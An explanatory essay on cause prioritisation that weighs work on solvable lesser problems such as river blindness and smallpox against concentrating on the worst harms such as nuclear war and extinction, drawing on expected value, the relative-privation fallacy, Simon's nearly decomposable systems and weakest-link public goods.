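# Working on lesser problems while a worse one remains: independence between problems and whether to concentrate on the worst harm

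## The dispute and the terms it uses

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems to decide which should receive the next unit of money or work. One disagreement within it is about whether to concentrate on the worst problem. Some people hold that effort should go to whatever most reduces the chance of the worst possible outcome, usually taken to be human extinction or something about as bad. Others hold that many smaller problems are solvable, that most of them have little to do with the worst one, and that they will go unsolved if everyone works only on the worst one.

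This dispute arises, for example, when someone asks a doctor who works on river blindness why she is not working to prevent nuclear war. River blindness (onchocerciasis) is caused by a parasitic worm spread by blackfly bites. The worm's larvae move through the skin and eyes, causing severe itching and sometimes permanent blindness. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports in *Onchocerciasis* (2025) that at least 252.3 million people needed preventive treatment in 2024 and 171.6 million received it. An estimate from 2017 put the number of people with vision loss from the disease at 1.15 million. To treat it, whole communities take a donated drug, ivermectin, at least once a year for 10 to 15 years, roughly the lifespan of the adult worm. The questioner accepts all of this but points out that a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that the worst such war might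 end civilisation.

The questioner's side starts from the view, held by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that a civilisation's first priority should be to survive, because an extinct civilisation cannot solve any of its other problems. This side also considers the danger real enough to act on. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* recalls that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one in three and even", and that one officer aboard a Soviet submarine prevented a nuclear strike by refusing to agree to it after the captain had ordered it. The loss would also reach far beyond the people alive at the time. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit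 thought that most people see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, but that the difference between the last two is much bigger, since only total extinction removes all later history. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, that history would include at least 10^16 lives (ten million billion). On this view, the doctor should compare the possible uses of her time by how much each lowers the chance of losing that future.

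The doctor's defenders argue that her work can be finished. River blindness has a known remedy, and WHO has verified five countries as free of it, most recently Niger in 2025. Maria Rebollo, a WHO doctor, told the WHO Foundation that many of the neglected tropical diseases, the group that includes river blindness, can "disappear into history", so that nobody has to deal with them again. In every year without a nuclear war, the people the doctor protects can see, and her working in a village instead of attending a conference does not make arms negotiators' task harder. There is also no queue of people waiting to replace her. In the WHO Foundation's *WHO’s Dr Maria Rebollo On Eliminating River Blindness*, Rebollo attributes the low investment to the fact that these diseases do not spread to richer regions. She observes that even a gift of $100 million over ten years is small for diseases that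 affect more than a billion people a year. It comes to about one cent per affected person per year. If everyone able to help moved to the greatest harm, people would keep losing their sight for lack of a drug that already exists.

People who argue about the doctor often treat three questions as one. The first is whether her work has any worth at all, and hardly anybody in this debate denies that it does. Bostrom's maxipok rule tells people to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls it a rule of thumb and grants that there are other moral ends.

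Where she should spend her next hour is a different question, and the answer depends on her as well as on the two problems. She has medical training and perhaps none in arms control. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* includes a separate score for "personal fit", on the grounds that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one, and that somebody who finds the work totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing. So a person could rank nuclear war above river blindness and still advise this doctor to stay where she is. The answer also depends on what other people are doing. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* says its writers might switch to another issue if those risks attracted a hundred times the resources.

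A whole society can divide its effort in ways that one person cannot, sending physicians to the river valleys and physicists to the arms talks. But it cannot assume that the best use of one more hour is the best use of all its hours. Advice that was right for the first thousand people to follow it may be wrong for the millionth, because the field has changed by then.

### The outcomes at stake

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The definition includes loss of potential because some outcomes short of extinction seem similarly bad. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) mentions a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that controls the whole world forever. An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, or a hazard that could cause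 one.

Nuclear war is such a hazard, but it need not be an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours thinks a nuclear winter severe enough to kill everyone is very unlikely, though it is unsure whether civilisation would recover from a lesser one. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord roughly guessed that there was about a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe through nuclear war over the next hundred years. The doctor's questioner may therefore have in mind the deaths that a war would cause or the smaller chance that it would destroy humanity's future, and these can require different work.

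An s-risk (short for suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, uses earlier writers' phrase "cosmically significant amounts". Writers differ on how s-risks relate to existential risks. ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, class them as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition, since they threaten to curtail humanity's potential permanently and drastically. The definition does not fit perfectly, because a future could contain astronomical suffering but far more happiness, with most of humanity's potential intact. People who agree to put the worst harm first may also disagree about which harm is worst. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs astronomical suffering, extinction and personal disasters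 against one another, partly because a measure that lowers one risk may raise another.

### Expected value and marginal benefit

Both sides need a way to compare a sure gain with a gamble. The usual one is expected value, the average of an act's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year. One programme would certainly prevent a tenth of the deaths, saving 100 lives a year. A vaccine project has a 10 per cent chance of preventing all of them and a 90 per cent chance of preventing none, so its expected value is also 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives a year. 80,000 Hours scores two such projects the same, but concedes that risk-averse people may not value them equally.

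80,000 Hours applies the same arithmetic to extinction. In its case for reducing existential risks, it multiplies a 3 per cent chance of extinction over the next century by a population of 10 billion to get 300 million expected deaths. This figure is a probability-weighted average of two outcomes, one in which everybody dies this way and one in which nobody does. The 3 per cent is the organisation's own judgement from some years ago, and nobody can check it against a record of past extinctions.

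The 300 million figure measures the size of a problem. Marginal benefit is the good done by the next unit of effort, and it is not always greater for a larger problem. By the figures in the 80,000 Hours framework, cancer accounts for 8 per cent of the world's ill health and malaria for 2.7 per cent, so eliminating cancer would do more good than eliminating malaria. But no donor can pay to eliminate either disease, and a donor with $1,000 needs to know what that $1,000 would change. Ageing is a larger problem still, behind almost two thirds of ill health by the same figures, but many scientists believe it is very hard to do anything about.

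Estimating the marginal benefit of work to prevent extinction requires knowing how much a given sum would lower its probability, as well as how bad extinction would be. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that $100 billion would lower the probability by one percentage point. With 10 billion people alive, that would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. A more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis, which 80,000 Hours cites but considers too conservative, is roughly $300,000 per life. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 300, though both come from people sympathetic to the work and count only the present generation.

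Marginal benefit usually falls as effort accumulates, because people take the best opportunities first. Economists call this diminishing returns. River blindness is a plausible example, since the next person may well cost more to treat than the last one did. About 80 million of the people who needed treatment in 2024 did not get it. WHO's list of research needs includes ways to reach marginalised and migratory groups, and safe strategies for places where a second worm, Loa loa, is also present. People who carry a lot of Loa loa sometimes react severely to the treatment, ivermectin.

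Returns do not always diminish, however. If a programme stops after eight years, adult worms may still be alive and transmission can resume, so the value of the early years depends partly on someone funding the later ones. 80,000 Hours considers diminishing returns the norm across a whole problem area, and expects increasing returns to be more common within single organisations.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

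The standard tool for estimating marginal benefit across very different problems is a product of three factors. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do, tractability is how far extra effort would solve it, and neglectedness is how little effort it now receives. 80,000 Hours calls the first two "scale" and "solvability". Made precise, each factor is a ratio:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

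The share of the problem solved is the denominator of the importance ratio and the numerator of the tractability ratio, so it cancels when the ratios are multiplied. The proportional increase in resources cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. This leaves good done divided by extra dollars, which is marginal benefit. The equation is therefore true by construction and can't support either side of the dispute. It is useful because people find the three ratios easier to estimate one at a time than marginal benefit itself.

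Tractability is usually the hardest to estimate. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might cut the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, and by 1 per cent where it is slow. The table below uses values from that range for two invented problems, then shows the result if the larger one had received far less money.

| | Smaller problem | Larger problem, well funded | Larger problem, poorly funded |
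|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained by solving all of it | 1 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Present spending | $10 million | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Healthy years gained per extra dollar | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

An extra dollar for the smaller problem adds a ten-millionth to present spending. Multiplying 1 million by 0.1 and dividing by 10 million gives 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or $100 per healthy year. The larger problem is a hundred times as big, but a healthy year there costs $10,000 while it is well funded. If its funding fell to $10 million, a healthy year would cost $10, a tenth of the cost for the smaller problem, so size alone doesn't determine where an extra dollar does more good.

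The calculation spreads the effect of a doubling evenly over every dollar in it. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, each doubling solves the same share of the problem, and the first dollar of a doubling does about 1.44 times as much as the average (the factor is 1 ÷ ln 2). This correction is the same for every problem, so it doesn't change the ranking. Two other difficulties are more serious. The formula can't be used where present spending is zero, because the proportional increase is undefined. A problem's score also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", simply because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. A fair comparison of river blindness with nuclear war therefore needs problems of similar breadth, and the same definition of each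 problem in all three ratios.

The formula also leaves open what counts as good and how to weigh one good against another, so the two sides can put very different numbers into it. The 80,000 Hours rubric ranks curing cancer level with a 0.1 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction, and saving 1,000 years of healthy life each year level with a reduction of 0.000001 per cent. Bostrom values a reduction of that same size, a millionth of a percentage point, at no less than 100 million human lives. Part of the gap may arise because 80,000 Hours intends its measures to track long-run effects, so a year of healthy life represents more than the year itself. The organisation also calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain. The sight that the doctor saves could be significant compared with work on extinction at the rubric's rate, but at Bostrom's rate the value of her work would depend almost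 entirely on whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

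## What follows from the existence of a worse problem

Suppose the doctor's questioner says only that river blindness does not deserve attention because nuclear war is worse. Most people would agree that nuclear war is worse, but it does not follow that river blindness deserves no attention. This mistake is known as the fallacy of relative privation, or the "not as bad as" fallacy. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, defines it as rejecting an argument by appealing to a more serious problem. In her example, a listener responded to a radio programme about President Trump's plan to ban certain flavours of vape pod by texting, "What about guns?" If the listener meant that the government should leave vaping alone until it had dealt with guns, Bowell thinks the message presented a false dilemma, since a government can surely deal with both. But she considers this reading uncharitable, because the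 listener may only have wanted to point out that the government was neglecting guns.

### The missing premises

The questioner can repair the argument by adding premises about effort. With A for the lesser problem and B for the worse one, a valid version runs:

1. B is worse than A.
2. The effort now going to A could go to B instead.
3. An hour or a dollar would do more good on B than on A.
4. B can absorb all of this effort, so that even the last hour moved would do more good there.
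5. Effort should go where it does the most good.
6. Therefore this effort should move from A to B.

Premise 1 is no longer needed, because the conclusion follows from the other premises even when B is the smaller problem. The size of a problem is at best evidence for premise 3, which is a claim about marginal benefit. The conclusion is also weaker than the one the questioner started with. It is only that a particular amount of effort should move from A to B, and A still deserves attention from everyone whose effort can't move or would do less good elsewhere.

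The added premises are sometimes true. A donor who has not yet chosen a charity can send $1,000 anywhere, and if the larger problem is badly underfunded, the money may well do more good there. The premises are less plausible for the doctor, since neither her training nor the donated ivermectin would help with arms control. Premise 4 may also be false, for instance if arms control organisations already have more applicants than they can use.

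### Horgan and the sceptics

A 2016 dispute among organised sceptics, who investigate and criticise claims about the paranormal and pseudoscience, shows how much depends on these premises. In *Dear "Skeptics," Bash Homeopathy and Bigfoot Less, Mammograms and War More*, a talk at a sceptics' conference in New York, the science journalist John Horgan divided their targets into soft and hard. Homeopathy, astrology and Bigfoot were soft targets. Hard targets were dubious claims promoted by prominent scientists and institutions, such as the claimed benefits of mass cancer testing. He called war the hardest target.

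Horgan asked sceptics to give less attention to homeopathy and more to war, but not to drop homeopathy altogether. He granted that such soft targets deserve criticism. He also supplied some of the missing premises. Believers in Bigfoot mostly ignore sceptics, he argued, so further criticism of them achieves little. The antiwar movement is weak, which suggests that an extra person might achieve more there. And war makes poverty, disease and political oppression worse, partly by diverting resources from their solution. He offered much less evidence that people practised in debunking homeopathy would be good at ending wars. The most suitable job he proposed for them was criticising the theory that war is innate, which he thinks is false and encourages fatalism.

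Steven Novella, a neurologist and a leading sceptic, replied twice. In NeuroLogica Blog's *John Horgan is "Skeptical of Skeptics"* (2016), he pointed out that sceptics already covered many of the hard targets, and linked to almost 40 articles on overdiagnosis in mainstream medicine. He added that homeopathy is a multi-billion-dollar industry, and that if sceptics don't oppose it, it is hard to see who will. Two days later, in NeuroLogica Blog's *Skepticism and the Fallacy of Relative Privation* (2016), he accused Horgan of that fallacy, which he said relies on the unstated premise that a problem's importance is the only valid criterion for choosing what to work on. Novella listed other criteria, including a writer's expertise, the public's interest in a topic, its usefulness for teaching people to reason, and whether anyone else is already doing the work. He also argued that a society might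 reasonably fund research in proportion to the problems it addresses, but that it does not follow that every researcher should work on the most urgent one.

Novella's reply is right about the bare argument but unfair to Horgan, because it describes him as wanting to end all war before anybody tackles quackery or global warming. The two men also disagree less about method than the word "fallacy" suggests. Novella's criteria, such as expertise and the absence of other critics, affect how much good he can do with an hour, so they are largely reasons to think that premise 3 is false in his own case.

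Novella allows an exception for people who are literally choosing between competing interests with limited resources. This exception is broad. He says he chooses topics dozens of times a week, and an evening spent writing about ghosts can't also be spent writing about vaccines. "We can do both" is often a good answer for a society, but not always for a person with one free evening.

Horgan also made concessions in Scientific American's *My Response to Responses to My Critique of "Skepticism"*. He said he had learned that sceptics constantly debate their priorities, and that he could have called his talk "Stuff You Care about Versus Stuff I Care About". But in Scientific American's *Meta-Skepticism*, he maintained that they had not settled those debates satisfactorily.

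### Complaints and comparisons

Horgan was addressing people who were deciding how to spend their time. The appeal to a worse problem does more harm when people use it to answer a complaint. If a woman who is losing her sight protests that no ivermectin has reached her village, she is claiming that something is wrong, and the danger of nuclear war has no bearing on whether she is right.

Bowell describes how asking "what about?" can silence a speaker. For example, when someone argues for a scholarship for a group underrepresented at universities, someone else may ask where the scholarships for white men are. The first speaker must then defend herself against a charge of bias, and nobody discusses whether the scholarship is a good idea. Bowell thinks this harms the speaker, because she loses credibility and the audience stops treating her as someone offering reasons. She thinks it also harms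 the audience, who miss a chance to learn something true. Her examples of this harm are mostly accusations of inconsistency, but bringing up a worse problem can change the subject in the same way.

Refusing to discuss lesser harms also undermines the ranking itself. Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, observe that nobody can rank bad things without first looking at each on its own. They add that moral evaluation is not always a matter of ranking. Johnson (2020), in *The Hypocrisy Juke*, suggests that anyone who wants to redirect a protester's energy should acknowledge that the concern is valid, then argue that something else is more pressing at the moment.

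Pointing to a worse problem can be a fair objection, though. Casey and Aikin argue that a reason for doing something is a reason for doing it rather than something else, so a neglected alternative can weaken it. In an example they borrow, a rescuer carries Tiny Tim out of a burning building when he could just as easily have carried out Tiny Tom too, and it is fair to ask, "What about Tom?" A health minister with a fixed budget has to ask the same kind of question about every programme, and it would be fair to criticise a minister who spent the whole budget on hay fever for neglecting worse diseases.

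A comparison can also expose an insincere reason. *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* (Barceló Aspeitia, 2020) discusses a scene from a television drama in which a wedding planner turns away a gay couple on religious grounds. A lawyer gets her to admit that she has planned weddings for divorced people, although Jesus condemned divorce and never mentioned homosexuality. This justifies suspecting that religion is not her real reason. Similarly, a man who mentions nuclear war only when someone asks him to donate to fight river blindness, and who never gives anything to prevent nuclear war, invites suspicion about his motives, though his comparison could still be correct.

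### Four senses of "worst"

People who agree that comparisons are legitimate may still be comparing different things. "The worst problem" can mean:

- the problem that is worst for each victim;
- the problem doing the largest total harm now;
- the problem with the largest expected loss;
- the problem with the worst possible outcome, however unlikely.

The table below applies all four to the same three problems, using invented figures. A disease kills 1,000 infants a year, and each loses 70 healthy years. Chronic headaches affect 100 million people, each of whom loses a twentieth of a healthy year annually, or two healthy years over four decades. An asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of striking this year and killing all 8 billion people, who would lose an average of 40 healthy years each. Neither illness can get much worse.

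| Healthy years lost | Infant disease | Headaches | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By each victim | 70 | 2 | 40 |
| In total, at the present yearly rate | 70,000 | 5 million | 0 |
| In expectation this year | 70,000 | 5 million | 320,000 |
| In the worst case this year | 70,000 | 5 million | 320 billion |

Every row ranks the problems in a different order. The infant disease is worst for each victim, followed by the asteroid and then headaches. By present harm, headaches come first and the asteroid last. By expected loss, headaches still come first, but the asteroid ranks above the infant disease. By worst possible outcome, the asteroid comes first and the infant disease last.

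Each sense has some appeal. A concern for the worst-off victim fits contractualism, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities has applied to cause prioritisation. On this moral theory, whether an act is wrong depends on whether one can justify it to other people. It would be hard to tell the parents of a dying infant that a great many headaches outweighed their child's life. A hospital manager planning next year's beds has good reason to look at present harm, but present harm is a poor guide to a danger that is growing or has not yet arrived. In March 2020 the journalist Owen Jones, whose article Bowell discusses, contrasted the 3,000 people whom the coronavirus had killed with the seven million whom air pollution kills every year. The comparison was accurate as a count of deaths so far, but the virus went on to kill millions. Jones wanted governments to treat climate change with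 the same urgency as the virus, not to do less about the virus, and Bowell counts his article as a good use of "what about?".

The difference between expected loss and worst possible outcome matters most in the dispute over extinction. A ranking by worst possible outcome ignores probability, so it would put the asteroid first even if the chance of an impact were one in a trillion. Few people would want to spend money on that basis. Expected loss accounts for probability, but it depends on whose losses count, and the table counts only people now alive. If an impact would also prevent the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of impact is an expected loss of ten billion lives, and the asteroid ranks far above headaches. A person who calls extinction the worst problem may therefore be relying on its probability, on the value of future generations, or only on how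 bad it would be.

None of the four rankings settles where the next dollar should go, since none of them measures marginal benefit.

### Whether nearly everyone is working on the wrong thing

If people may work only on the worst problem, nearly everyone is working on the wrong thing. Daniel Loxton, who has co-written a book on Bigfoot, made this point in reply to Horgan in Skeptic's *Bigfoot Versus the Quest for World Peace?* (2016). He argued that almost everything almost everybody does, including Horgan's own science writing, is less important than ending war. The wiki article *Not as bad as* quotes a more extreme version, in which only the person who has it worst in every way has any right to complain. The argument is a regress because each problem gives way to a worse one until only one is left.

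The regress refutes the view only with the further premise that it is impossible for nearly everyone to be working on the wrong thing. Supporters of the view can deny this premise. Most people choose their work because it pays, interests them or is nearby, and there is no reason to expect those motives to lead them to where they would do the most good. Majorities have also neglected great wrongs, such as slavery.

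Loxton prefers to ask whether a topic is important enough to justify the few people who work on it. A 2012 survey found that 7 per cent of Americans thought Bigfoot was definitely real, or 23 million people by his calculation, and he knows of perhaps a dozen people who have done serious sceptical work on it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the work is worthless. But those dozen people might still do more good elsewhere, especially since Loxton himself considers belief in Bigfoot mostly harmless.

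The rule that everyone should work on the worst problem fails because following it would make that problem harder to solve. If everybody worked on preventing nuclear war, nobody would grow the food that arms negotiators need. Johnson compares the rule to a basketball team whose five players all guard the opponents' best player, leaving the other four free to score. A fifth defender on the best player adds very little compared with a first defender on one of the others.

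Putting each hour where it does the most good avoids this result, because with diminishing returns, further hours on the worst problem eventually do less good than hours spent elsewhere. This rule may still imply that a great many people could do more good in other jobs, which its supporters accept.

It also doesn't follow that these people are acting wrongly. Someone could believe that Loxton would do more good in arms control and also that he is entitled to write about Bigfoot. The ranking implies a duty only if people are always obliged to do the most good they can, and many moral philosophers reject that requirement as too demanding.

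## What makes one problem independent of another

The doctor's defenders say that her work has little to do with nuclear war. This could mean any of three things about a problem A and another problem B:

- **Causal independence:** solving A does not change the size or difficulty of B.
- **Evaluative independence:** the worth of solving A does not depend on whether anyone solves B.
- **Independence of resources:** nobody could readily move the people, money and skills used on A to B.

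Two problems can lack one kind of independence and still have the other two. In the 1960s, the campaigns against smallpox and malaria competed for the same health budgets, so their resources were not independent. They were independent in the other two ways, because a smallpox vaccination has no effect on malaria, and a child saved from smallpox is better off even if malaria persists.

Smallpox and civil war were not causally independent, because wars made smallpox harder to stop. Bangladesh had been free of the disease until refugees from its war of independence brought it back in 1972. The two problems were independent in other ways, since vaccinators and peace negotiators have different skills, and peace is worth having whether or not smallpox persists.

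Evaluative independence can also fail on its own. Suppose two bridges collapse on the only road to a town, and each has its own repair crew and a budget that the crew can't spend elsewhere. Repairing one bridge doesn't make the other easier to repair. But no lorry can reach the town until both are open, so the first repair is worth nothing without the second.

The three kinds of independence affect the dispute differently. If the doctor's skills and money could not move to arms control, the questioner's argument rests on a false premise. If her work has evaluative independence, her patients' sight is worth saving even while the danger of war remains. Causal independence helps her case less. It means that her work makes nuclear war neither more nor less likely, so a person who ranks work only by its effect on the worst outcome will score hers at zero.

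### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The structure of complex systems gives a general reason to expect many problems to be roughly independent. Herbert Simon (1962) observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems tend to consist of parts within parts, with stronger interactions inside each part than between parts. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its main parts are weak but not negligible.

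His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose neighbouring cubicles start 16 degrees apart, as do the average temperatures of neighbouring rooms, and that the difference between cubicles halves every hour and the difference between rooms every two days. After six hours, the cubicles differ by a quarter of a degree, while the rooms still differ by almost 15 degrees. After ten days, the rooms differ by only half a degree.

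Simon concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change over the long run. He suggested that much of the world is like this, because "most things are only weakly connected with most other things".

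Simon was explaining how systems behave, but his account also applies to repairing them. Someone can fix a heater in one room this afternoon without inspecting the rest of the building. Similarly, a doctor can treat a village this year without following the arms talks.

Working on parts separately can take far less work than tackling them all at once. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to 500, because the thief can set one dial and leave it alone while working on the next.

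This result depends on the clicks. People working on a separate problem also need some sign of whether they are succeeding, and that sign is much clearer for some problems than for others. Smallpox causes an unmistakable rash, so health workers could count cases once they looked for them properly, whereas nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented.

Simon's parable of two watchmakers suggests a further condition, that progress on one problem must last when people leave it for another. Both watchmakers make watches of about 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces whenever he puts them down. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, so he loses little work when interrupted. If each part added carries a 1 per cent chance of interruption, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Simon used the story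 to explain why complex things evolve from stable smaller ones, but it also applies to choosing which problems to finish one at a time. An eradicated disease stays gone when the workers leave. River blindness can return if treatment ends before transmission has stopped, much as Tempus's watches fall apart when he puts them down.

Near-decomposability has limits, and several of them support the doctor's questioner. One is time, because an ivermectin programme takes years, and over that period it depends on whether the country stays peaceful and solvent. Another is that some parts of a system connect to nearly everything. Simon found the economy nearly decomposable except for consumption, which has strong links to most industries. Nuclear war would be an extreme case, because it would damage hospitals, roads, harvests and governments at once, and problems that are independent in an ordinary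 year might not be independent then.

The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies a difficulty with non-linear causes, whose effects are out of proportion to their size. A weak connection between two parts is safe to ignore only if small disturbances stay small. The submarine officer's refusal during the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, was a small event with potentially enormous effects.

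Simon also conceded that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thought that they were common in nature, but acknowledged that people may fail to notice or understand the systems that are not. His argument therefore makes it reasonable to guess at first that two distant problems are independent, but evidence about those particular problems can overturn that guess.

### Smallpox during the Cold War

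The eradication of smallpox is a good test of independence, because the United States and the Soviet Union achieved it together while threatening each other with nuclear weapons. The historian Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* traces the campaign to May 1958, when Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to WHO's governing assembly. WHO adopted the goal in 1959 but gave it little money. The United States was backing a rival campaign against malaria and was unenthusiastic about a Soviet idea. It came to support the smallpox campaign in 1965, when malaria eradication was failing and President Johnson wanted to repair the damage the Vietnam War was doing to America's reputation.

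According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, the intensified campaign against smallpox began on 1 January 1967, when the disease was killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year. The United States provided much of the money, and the Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. Health workers at first tried to vaccinate entire populations, but later concentrated on finding outbreaks, isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them. They recorded the last endemic case in Somalia in October 1977. After two years of searching for more cases, the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

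The campaign cost $298 million, of which international donors paid $98 million and the affected countries $200 million. By the Center's figures, this was less than smallpox had been costing the world every three months in the late 1960s, counting vaccination, medical care and lost production. The total leaves out what countries spent on eliminating smallpox before 1967. Our World in Data's *Smallpox* notes that many of those efforts predate any records of public health spending, so nobody knows the full cost.

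If smallpox had gone on killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year, it would have killed 56 to 74 million between 1978 and 2014. This is consistent with an estimate of at least 50 million lives saved by 2014 from Giving What We Can, which encourages donations to effective charities. On this estimate, eradication cost about $4 to $5 per life saved. The true number of deaths averted could be lower, because national vaccination programmes would probably have continued to reduce smallpox, or higher, because the population of the affected countries has grown. Even if eradication prevented only a tenth as many deaths, preventing each death would have cost about $50.

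Throughout these years, the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. They agreed to limit some weapons in 1972, but the danger remains today. If health workers had waited for someone to remove it, smallpox might still be killing people.

Eradicating smallpox seems to have had little effect on the danger of nuclear war. Manela thinks the two countries could cooperate partly because their top leaders paid little attention to the campaign after approving it. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by an American foreign policy institute, describes the campaign as a practical application of détente, the easing of Cold War tension. On that description, détente helped cause the campaign, which gives little reason to think the campaign made war less likely.

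The Cold War had a much stronger influence on smallpox, and it was partly helpful, which shows that a worse problem can make a lesser one easier to solve. Soviet leaders wanted to challenge American influence in WHO, and American officials hoped to win support in poorer countries. Manela calls it a paradox that competition between the superpowers helped produce perhaps their most successful collaboration. If the rivalry had ended in 1960, smallpox eradication might have been harder to fund.

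Smallpox and international security looked almost unconnected during the eradication campaign, but its success created a further small connection that has lasted for decades. Once smallpox had gone, countries stopped vaccinating against it, but laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta kept samples of the virus. Vaccination prevents infection for at least a decade, and some studies have found partial protection after 30 years, so most people alive today probably have little or no immunity. A deliberate release would now be more dangerous than in 1967. An accidental release is also possible. In 1978 the virus escaped within a British laboratory building, infecting two people and killing one.

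Evaluative independence was close to complete. A child whom the campaign saved in 1978 has already lived the years since, and a later war cannot undo that. Future benefits were less secure. If each year carried a 1 per cent chance of a war that ended all further benefit, the expected number of deaths averted over 40 years would fall by about 18 per cent. The loss is modest because the campaign's benefits began at once. At the same risk, a project whose entire benefit arrived after 500 years would lose more than 99 per cent of its expected value.

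The smallpox campaign was independent of efforts to prevent nuclear war in the people it needed, but only partly in the money. It employed more than 150,000 health workers, most of them from the affected countries, and few could have negotiated an arms treaty. Donors could have spent their $98 million on preventing war, though Manela describes the campaign's budget as "small change" beside American military spending. In practice, the campaign competed for money with other health programmes. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), many donors preferred to fund things such as healthcare infrastructure, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, declined to contribute at all. In 1967, malaria was therefore a more realistic alternative use of the money than preventing nuclear war.

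Supporters of the campaign also had good reasons for choosing smallpox over malaria. The mosquitoes that carry malaria were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT. Smallpox passed directly between people, no animal harboured it, and an effective vaccine already existed. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith remarked, "Having vaccine, we identified smallpox." He was right that smallpox became a target because it was tractable, but that is a sensible reason to choose a problem if the problem is also large.

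But smallpox is an unusually favourable example. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the one against smallpox has succeeded. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and had spent more than $18 billion by the time of the case study without eradicating the disease. Someone trying to pick a solvable problem in advance can't expect to do as well as the best case in history.

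Smallpox also shows how much the comparison with war depends on what one counts. In *The Moral Imperative Towards Cost-effectiveness*, Toby Ord argues that progress against smallpox saves more lives each year than lasting world peace would. He compares at least 2.5 million deaths averted a year with the average of 2.3 million a year that war and genocide caused in the twentieth century. With the Center's estimate of 1.5 to 2 million smallpox deaths in 1966, peace would save slightly more lives. More importantly, the twentieth-century average includes no large nuclear war, which is what worries the doctor's questioner.

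The same $298 million could instead have been spent on preventing extinction. At the rate that 80,000 Hours considers plausible today, $100 billion for one percentage point, it would lower the risk by about 0.003 of a percentage point. In a world of 10 billion people, that is roughly 300,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than smallpox eradication saved. But at Bostrom's valuation, which includes future generations, the same reduction is worth about 300 billion lives. Because the two problems are independent, people could solve smallpox first, but someone who accepts Bostrom's valuation could still think that the money should have gone to preventing extinction.

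### Weakest links

The smallpox campaign could succeed while the arms race continued, but only if every country eliminated the disease. Countries that had eliminated it kept vaccinating in case travellers brought it back. CSIS reports that the United States was still spending $15–20 million a year on this.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) studied situations like this for public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. He pointed out that the total benefit can be the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, or the largest, as when several people compete for a single prize that benefits everybody. Economists had usually assumed that it was the sum of everyone's contributions. In a correction to the article, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution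 of person i and X is the amount available to everyone.

The same rules can describe how separate problems combine. Suppose three parts of a health programme score 3, 5 and 9, and there is enough money to raise one of them by a point.

| How the parts combine | Result now | After adding 1 to the 3 | After adding 1 to the 5 | After adding 1 to the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
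| Weakest link (minimum) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The sum applies to three clinics in different towns, each treating its own patients. The minimum applies if lorries can move 3,000 doses of vaccine a week, a cold store can hold 5,000 and a factory can make 9,000. Only 3,000 doses a week would arrive, so enlarging the factory would waste money. The maximum applies to three laboratories developing the same vaccine, if patients need only the best version.

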